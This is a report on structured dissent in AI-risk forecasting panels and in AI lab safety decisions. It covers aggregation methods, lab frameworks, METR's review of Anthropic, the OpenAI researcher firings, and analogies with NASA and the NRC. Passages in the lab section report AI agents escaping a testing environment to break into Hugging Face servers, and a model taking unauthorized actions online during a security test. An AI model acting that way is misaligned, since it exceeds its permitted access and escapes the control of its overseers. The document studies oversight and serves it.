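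The debate changed each aggregate by at most one percentage point, but using the geometric mean instead of the mean lowers the original forecast by five points. Because the debate lowered the mean and raised the other two aggregates, the organizers could truthfully report that it made the panel less worried or more worried. Suppose a government would adopt a costly safety rule if the risk were above 5 percent. Both before and after the debate, it would adopt the rule if it used the mean and reject it if it used either of the other aggregates.

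The three methods differ because they are sensitive to different people's forecasts. Farid's forecast alone accounts for well over half of the original mean. If Ana had said 0.0001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the mean would still round to 7.1 percent and the median would not change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. A single forecast of exactly zero would make it zero. This is worrying because people estimate tiny probabilities unreliably, as the institute's survey of the public showed. The median avoids both problems, but it ignores how far away the extreme forecasts are.

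The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors push the average probability toward 50 percent, because forecasts near zero have little room to err downward. If the best estimate is 1 percent and two people miss it by a factor of ten in opposite directions, their forecasts will be 0.1 and 10 percent, which average about 5 percent. The median of a large panel does not have this bias, and arguably the average of log-odds doesn't either.

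Panelists may instead hold rival theories of how AI will develop, only one of which is right. Someone who gives each of the six theories an equal chance should use the mean, because that is how probabilities combine across mutually exclusive possibilities. The differences in worldview found in the 2023 study look more like rival theories than random errors, which favors the mean, although some of the spread is surely noise. No outcome can show which method works best for a single forecast about 2100, so the organizers should choose a main method before they see the forecasts and publish the results of all three methods.

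Published estimates of AI risk use different kinds of average, so readers who compare them should check which kind each source reports. Saeri and colleagues report means, the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians, and Samotsvety's list uses a geometric mean.

### Is a single number too precise?

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that trading estimates of the probability of doom is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." Harford also recalls a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether mainframes would supply it, rather than laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have helped them.

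*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the more technical criticism that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6 that a star will come up. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who goes by the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3. Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, as with the unseen sides.

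Lohn proposes describing each expert's view with three numbers that add up to one. They are certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The probability is then C/(C + N), which does not depend on ignorance at all. Lohn shows that two people with the starting forecasts of the two camps in 2023 could, in principle, be equally certain of catastrophe:

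| | C | N | I | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These two would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that the real camps differed this way, because each gave positive reasons for its view. But the example shows that a probability can reveal little about the evidence behind it. The concerned person's 25 percent is also fragile, since it would rise to 50 percent if N fell from 0.0015 to 0.0005.

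Lohn recommends continuing to ask experts for probabilities, and also asking how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. A panel can easily add these two questions when it records private forecasts. Replacing probabilities altogether would be a mistake because, as Lohn concedes, the rules for combining the alternative measures can give strange and varied results. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32 percent if the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, but 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule, if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn also concedes that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have practiced more.

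Forecasters who claim total ignorance can never be wrong, because they give no probability to score. They can instead give a probability and show how little they know by saying how far they expect evidence on a crux to move it. Someone who knows little should expect a good piece of evidence to move their forecast a long way.

Forecasts without numbers have the same problem. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader may take that to mean 2 percent within five years and another 40 percent within one, and neither can check whether it was a good forecast. Numbers also let researchers track how beliefs about risks and policies change over time, as Karger argued to Rodriguez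 and Harris. To answer Harford's point about the mainframes, the panel should publish its reasons and cruxes with the number, so that readers can see what kind of future each forecaster has in mind.

### Who chooses the sides?

A panel's aggregate forecast can depend heavily on whom the organizers invite. In the 2023 collaboration, every skeptic ended at 2 percent or below and every concerned participant at 2.4 percent or above. Each group had 11 people, so the median of all 22 fell between the two groups, at 2.2 percent. If the organizers had recruited 12 skeptics and 10 concerned participants, the median would probably have been 2 percent or lower.

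Open recruitment does not eliminate selection bias. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Only 20 percent of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed its survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection bias among the general weaknesses of expert surveys, along with sensitivity to wording and to numbers that respondents have just seen.

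Giving each camp the same number of debaters can also create false balance. If 54 people in a pool of 60 put the risk below 1 percent, a debate between three of them and three of the other six looks like an even split among experts. Equal numbers could likewise overstate support for the skeptics if most of the pool were worried.

A debate should give a minority view a full hearing, since it may be right, without implying that half the field agrees. The best way to do this is to separate the debate from the estimate of what experts think. Organizers can choose panelists at random from each part of the range of recorded forecasts, then publish the whole pool's forecasts beside the panel's so that readers can see how common each view is. The pool may still not represent the field, so organizers also need to report whom they invited and how many agreed to take part.

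### Are the hours worth it?

The eight steps would take the six panelists 66 hours and the organizers about 40, plus a few minutes for each person in the wider pool. That is far less than in 2023, when the median skeptic alone worked 80 hours. But the organizers could spend the same money on a survey of many more people, and taking a median costs almost nothing.

Organizers can save much of the time by checking, after the private forecasts, whether the debate could change a decision. If a safety rule is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05 percent, all six hypothetical panelists already support it. If it is worthwhile only above 5 percent, they disagree, and the debate may be worth holding. Organizers should also keep to one main question, since participants in the 2022 tournament were given too many.

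*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a version of Delphi in which generative AI supports the process, which might shorten it and reduce dropout. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' answers dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and did little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant here because a benchmark without discussion underestimates people if discussion makes them more accurate.

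### The missing experiment

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared forms of structured dissent among human forecasters on AI questions. Good Judgment still cites the Good Judgment Project, which ended about a decade ago, as the strongest randomized evidence it knows of that teams forecast better than individuals.

A useful trial would begin by forming six-person panels with similar spreads of private forecasts. The researchers would then randomly assign each panel to independent work, Delphi, devil's advocacy or adversarial collaboration. Members of the independent panels would research the questions alone, and the researchers would combine each panel's forecasts. The adversarial collaboration panels would follow steps 5 and 6 of the procedure above.

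Every panel would spend the same number of hours, so that the effect of debate isn't confused with the effect of more work. The independent panels are needed for comparison because forecasts also change without debate, as the institute's expert panel's forecasts did between 2025 and 2026.

The questions would concern AI and resolve within a year. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasts of the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems, where progress outpaced most expectations. Every panel would answer its assigned questions on the same day, to prevent the choices about timing that complicate the Good Judgment Project's results. The main outcome would be the Brier score of each panel's aggregate forecast, calculated with a method the researchers chose in advance. They would also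 record individual accuracy, the gap between opponents' forecasts, and how well each side could state the other's reasons.

The trial would need a lot of questions. Suppose one panel from each condition answers every question, and the researchers compare two conditions by subtracting one panel's Brier score from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of independent questions needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.02 is

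n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15/0.02)² = 7.84 × 56.25 = 441.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detection (power). The table shows how the number changes with other assumptions.

| Standard deviation of the differences | To detect 0.02 | To detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 questions | 196 questions |
| 0.10 | 196 questions | 784 questions |
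| 0.15 | 441 questions | 1,764 questions |

Experiments with AI forecasters suggest which rows and columns are realistic. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* had groups of three models forecast 202 questions before and after reading each other's reasoning. The standard deviation of the change in Brier score ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across four conditions. Panels of different people would probably vary more than the same models before and after a discussion, so 0.15 is a reasonable guess for them. Groups of different models with the same information improved by only 0.009, and a human trial looking for an effect of that size might need more than 1,700 questions.

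Even 441 questions are likely too few. Many AI questions depend on the same product launch or new technique, so they are not independent. If the questions come in groups of five and their results have a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the trial needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many, or about 794. Comparing three forms of debate with independent work also creates three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for that raises the original 441 to about 590.

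At one hour per person per question, 441 questions for four panels of six would take 10,584 hours. No panel could answer all of them, so the researchers might use 20 panels in each condition, or 480 people, with each panel answering about 22 questions. Allowing for differences in skill between panels would raise the requirement further. This is expensive, but organizations that already pay for AI forecasts could afford it, and the researchers could start with the two conditions that seem most promising.

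Researchers could pilot these designs more cheaply with AI forecasters. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies forecast 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup, such as who would win each knockout match. The models exchanged messages of about seven words until they agreed on a forecast. These forecasts had better Brier scores than the average of the models' independent ones. In two other tasks, neither of which involved forecasting, copies of the same model gained nothing from talking, just as in the study with 202 questions. Both results support recruiting people who think differently. However, language models have no reputations to defend and no careers tied to their forecasts, so they can't show how human opponents would behave.

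Even a successful trial would not show whether a procedure that improves forecasts for next year also improves forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the 2022 tournament's remaining questions to compare accuracy over short periods with accuracy over five to eight years.

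## Dissent procedures for safety teams in AI labs

An AI lab can't leave a disagreement about risk open for years, as a forecasting panel can. When a model is ready, someone has to decide whether to release it, train it further or hold it back, often within days. The people deciding work from evidence that outsiders can't see, and their company makes money if they release the model.

The commercial stake matters even if everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose a four-week delay to strengthen a model's safeguards would cost a lab $20 million. The work would halve the probability p of a serious incident in the first year, and an incident would do $1 billion in damage. The delay is worthwhile if

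0.5 × p × $1 billion > $20 million,

which means whenever p is above 4 percent. If the lab itself would bear only $100 million of the damage, the delay pays for the lab only when p is above 40 percent. An employee and an outsider could both put the risk at 10 percent and still want opposite decisions. A better forecast cannot resolve that conflict, so it matters who decides and who can overrule them.

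### Where a critic can intervene

A lab starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI system might cause harm. It then tests the system, writes a safety case, decides whether to go ahead and later reviews the outcome. A critic can find different mistakes at each stage.

When the lab chooses its threat model, a critic can look for missing routes to harm. At the testing stage, they can ask whether the test could have given a worrying result. For a safety case, the most useful question may be whether the safeguards work everywhere the argument assumes they do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's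 models. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them. A critic could have found the gap by listing everyone with access and checking whether the filters covered them.

At the decision stage, a critic can compare the evidence with the lab's own rules. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that one of OpenAI's internal models seemed to have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development continues. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused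 its largest planned reinforcement learning run, tightened its controls and began preparing a new version of the framework. The break-in could explain these changes, so they aren't evidence that the criticism worked.

A dated log of objections would make it easier for later reviewers to find out whether anyone had warned of a danger and what happened to those warnings. In one of Anthropic's security incidents in 2026, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for an independent review by METR. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger.

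### What the labs' own rules provide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the promised revision may change the arrangements below. OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet California and EU law, but it still bases its decisions on the *Preparedness Framework*. The table uses Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from September 2025.

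| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | Internal safety and responsibility councils |
| Internal challenge | Staff comment on each risk report | A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence | The councils review plans for reducing the risk |
| Outside review | Compulsory in rare cases | Optional | Optional |
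| Reports of broken rules | A dedicated channel, anonymous if the employee wishes | The company's policy on raising concerns | No channel specific to the framework |

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its specialists draft a risk report, and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Afterward, they send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. At least 200 employees can read the final report without redactions.

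Anthropic's board and trust must approve a report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risk from other companies' AI. Outside review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. A model would qualify as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had probably doubled the pace of progress.

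In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review at other times. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August risk report. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the lab can decide without waiting for them.

Employees can report suspected violations of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to several people, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

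However, this channel is for reporting broken rules, so a researcher who thinks a 1 percent risk is really 10 percent may have nothing to report. They can comment on the risk report, but the policy does not require anyone to answer.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments. As *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive can reject the advice, and the board can reverse that decision. Nobody in this process has to present the strongest case against release.

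Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and before some large internal deployments. Its framework does not say what employees should do if they think the councils reviewing the safety case made the wrong decision.

Outside reviewers have also begun comparing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part. METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

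### How METR disputed Anthropic's evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had made, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

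Opus 4.6 already did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to rule the danger out, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether modest improvements to the surrounding software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found several problems:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had privately thought the chance was 40 percent, they would have seemed to agree that the model was safe.
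- The survey asked about abilities "we don't expect to see," which could have encouraged reassuring answers.
- Five people at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted these employees to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same for those who gave reassuring ones.
- METR's earlier research on programmers had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

Following up only on worrying survey answers can hide real disagreement. In a hypothetical example, 4 of 16 employees think a model is dangerous and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey records six worrying answers, three of them mistakes. If the company checks only those six, it corrects the three mistakes but misses the worried employee who gave a reassuring answer, so it counts three worried employees instead of four. METR saw summaries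 of the actual follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure, so it called the one-sided follow-up a minor issue.

METR had larger objections to the argument. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate AI research, but METR argued that AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also assumed that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in other sciences. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it.

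METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. In May, METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had written that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR's other objections remained, and Anthropic's conclusion did not change.

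METR accepted that conclusion partly because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. The review exposed weak reasoning and suggested better surveys, but it came too late to affect the release.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants to limit future publication checks to redactions. Until then, published disputes may not represent all the disputes that occur.

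METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI in March 2026. Anthropic revised the report after the first version of the review, and METR saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic published a 2025 pilot report on the same risk alongside reviews by its internal team and METR. The company did not accept every criticism, and thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but it chose to publish without waiting for consensus, which let readers see what remained in dispute.

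### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," which it called a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company alleges a pattern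 of misconduct by the three researchers but gives no details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave was access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had granted this access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when Wang asked. Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from shared documents and checked with managers.

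They also deny leaking information to the press about a kind of AI model that is harder to monitor. They say the rules for the break-in investigation were still developing as they worked.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. An independent investigator with access to the emails, IT requests and policies could check the specific claims in their account.

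Korbak and colleagues also worry that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts. This could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to do. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set clear rules on working with outside organizations and to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

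Nobody has published figures showing whether OpenAI employees now raise fewer concerns. But fear of reporting would do the most damage where few people know about a problem, so secrecy inside a lab makes each potential dissenter more important. Suppose each person who notices a fault has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If ten people notice it, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will report it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 40 percent. When only two people notice the fault, it falls from 51 percent to about 10 percent.

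Employees who lose faith in internal procedures can quit and go public. Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the resulting posts. Public warnings can pressure a lab, but when the employee quits, the lab loses a critic who could have examined its next safety case from the inside.

### Legal protection for employees

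California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. AI developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Act also protects reports that a developer has broken the Act itself. Because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, this can include reports that a company has breached its own framework.

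Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly update the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

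The law gives less help to someone who only disagrees with a forecast. An employee who puts the risk at 5 percent when the official estimate is 1 percent may have trouble showing a specific and substantial danger. Journalists and private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients, so talking to them does not by itself earn protection under this Act, though other employment laws may apply. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

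These protections usually take effect after a company has punished someone. A lawsuit can compensate an employee, but it is unlikely to finish before the release they were worried about.

### NASA, the nuclear regulator and the State Department

For decades, several US agencies have given employees a formal right to dissent. Their experience shows more about how organizations treat objections than about whether the objections improve decisions.

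In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth because foam had damaged its wing at launch. The official investigation found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Safety cases in AI labs are meant to keep the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but a rushed critic can easily end up having to prove that a system is unsafe.

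Under NASA's dissent procedure, the two sides write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, then take the dispute to the next level of management. A dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. NASA also gives its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from project managers, so that people who are not responsible for the project's schedule review some objections.

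In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because of the remaining danger from foam. NASA administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials put their objections on record but did not appeal. The crew returned safely in July, but this is weak evidence of who had judged the risk better, since even a launch with a 1 percent chance of disaster would succeed 99 times out of 100.

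At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against an official position. A three-person panel, including one member chosen from names the employee suggests, reviews the opinion. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure to argue for shutting it down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected the argument in 2014, and the plant kept running.

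The NRC forbids retaliation, but a 2018 study by its staff reported that some employees who had formally disagreed believed they had suffered for it. Such beliefs don't prove retaliation, but they can discourage others from using the procedure.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971 so that diplomats could challenge policy in messages to senior officials. The department's rules call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and forbid reprisals. In April 1971, 20 Americans in East Pakistan protested their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon did not change the policy, and Archer Blood, the consul general who sent the message, lost his post.

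Later messages have had many more signatures but not much more visible effect. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the Obama administration did not order them. In 2017, about a thousand signed a protest against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go." In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse. It fell about a month later, so the warning was right, but several other officials and analysts had also expected a collapse.

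The best-known cases are a poor guide to success rates because disputes resolved quietly seldom reach the news. There appears to be no public record of how often these agencies' dissenters and decision-makers turned out to be right. The procedures also give critics different amounts of power. An objection at NASA can reach someone able to stop a launch, while a dissenting diplomat is entitled only to an answer. Anthropic's staff feedback reaches the top of the company, but staff are not guaranteed an answer.

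### One release decision, step by step

A lab could combine these ideas as follows, using the invented figures from the start of the section. The lab wants to release a model on Friday, and it will delay if the risk of a serious incident in the first year is above 4 percent. It defines "serious incident" in writing so that nobody can argue later about whether one occurred.

On Monday, before any meeting, five reviewers read the safety case and privately write down how likely they think a serious incident is if the lab releases the model in its current form.

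| Reviewer | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case author | 1% | 3% |
| Head of testing | 1% | 4% |
| Security engineer | 2% | 5% |
| Outside reviewer | 6% | 7% |
| Biosecurity researcher | 15% | 12% |
| Median | 2% | 5% |

The biosecurity researcher becomes the critic. This person already thinks the release is too dangerous, so nobody has to pretend to disagree. On Tuesday the critic submits two objections: the filters may not cover contractors' accounts, and the lab tested an older version of the model.

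The safety case author has to reply in writing by Wednesday evening. The author checks the accounts and finds that the critic is right about the filters. The other objection is wrong, because the testing team had repeated the important tests on the latest version. All five reviewers revise their estimates privately on Thursday, and the median rises to 5 percent. Even the critic's estimate changes, since one of the two objections turned out to be wrong.

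The head of deployment, whom the lab has named to make the decision, chooses to release on Friday anyway, and writes that the team can extend the filters within a week and that a competitor plans to launch on Monday. The critic can see from this written reasoning that the dispute is no longer about the probability.

The critic appeals to a board committee whose members' pay does not depend on the release. The release must wait up to three days for the committee's answer. At a 5 percent risk, a four-week delay would cost $20 million and prevent an expected $25 million in damage, so the committee orders the delay.

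Holding a release for three days while considering an appeal costs about $2.1 million at the same daily rate. If each successful appeal gains a net $5 million, as in this case, the wait pays for itself when at least 30 percent of appeals succeed. At the critic's estimate of 12 percent, the delay would gain $40 million, so a success rate of about 5 percent would be enough.

After the extra work, the author puts the risk at 2 percent and the critic puts it at 6 percent. A year passes with no serious incident. The author's Brier score is 0.0004 and the critic's is 0.0036, but the result barely helps show which of them is the better judge. An observer who had considered the two forecasts equally plausible should now favor the author's forecast by only 51 to 49.

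The lab therefore also scores predictions that it can check sooner. Before the release, both people forecast whether outside testers would find another group of accounts without filters within 90 days. The author said 10 percent and the critic said 60. The testers found one, so the author scores 0.81 and the critic 0.16, where lower is better. Over many releases, the lab could use these scores to tell whether the critic sees real problems or objects to everything. Israel's devil's advocate unit has no such public record.

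If the lab had canceled the release, nobody could have scored the forecasts of an incident, but the shorter-term questions about the filters and tests would still have had answers.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Independent written probabilities | Experiments on estimation, though not of AI risk |
| A critic who really disagrees | Experiments on group discussion and problem-solving, though not on AI safety decisions |
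| A written reply | Business experiments in which groups had to respond to a critique, and analogy with NASA |
| A named decision-maker | Analogy with NASA |
| A route past that person | Analogy with NASA and the NRC |
| Later scoring | The mathematics of the Brier score, but no trial in a lab |

A lab could test some of these steps on itself. Large companies update their models many times a year, and most updates carry little risk. The lab could randomly assign half of the minor updates to the full procedure and half to its usual review, then have outside testers look for faults that each review missed, without telling them which review an update had received. This would show whether the procedure finds more ordinary faults and how many hours it takes. It would not show whether the procedure prevents catastrophes, which are too rare to count, but it would give the lab evidence from its own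 work instead of an analogy with space shuttles.
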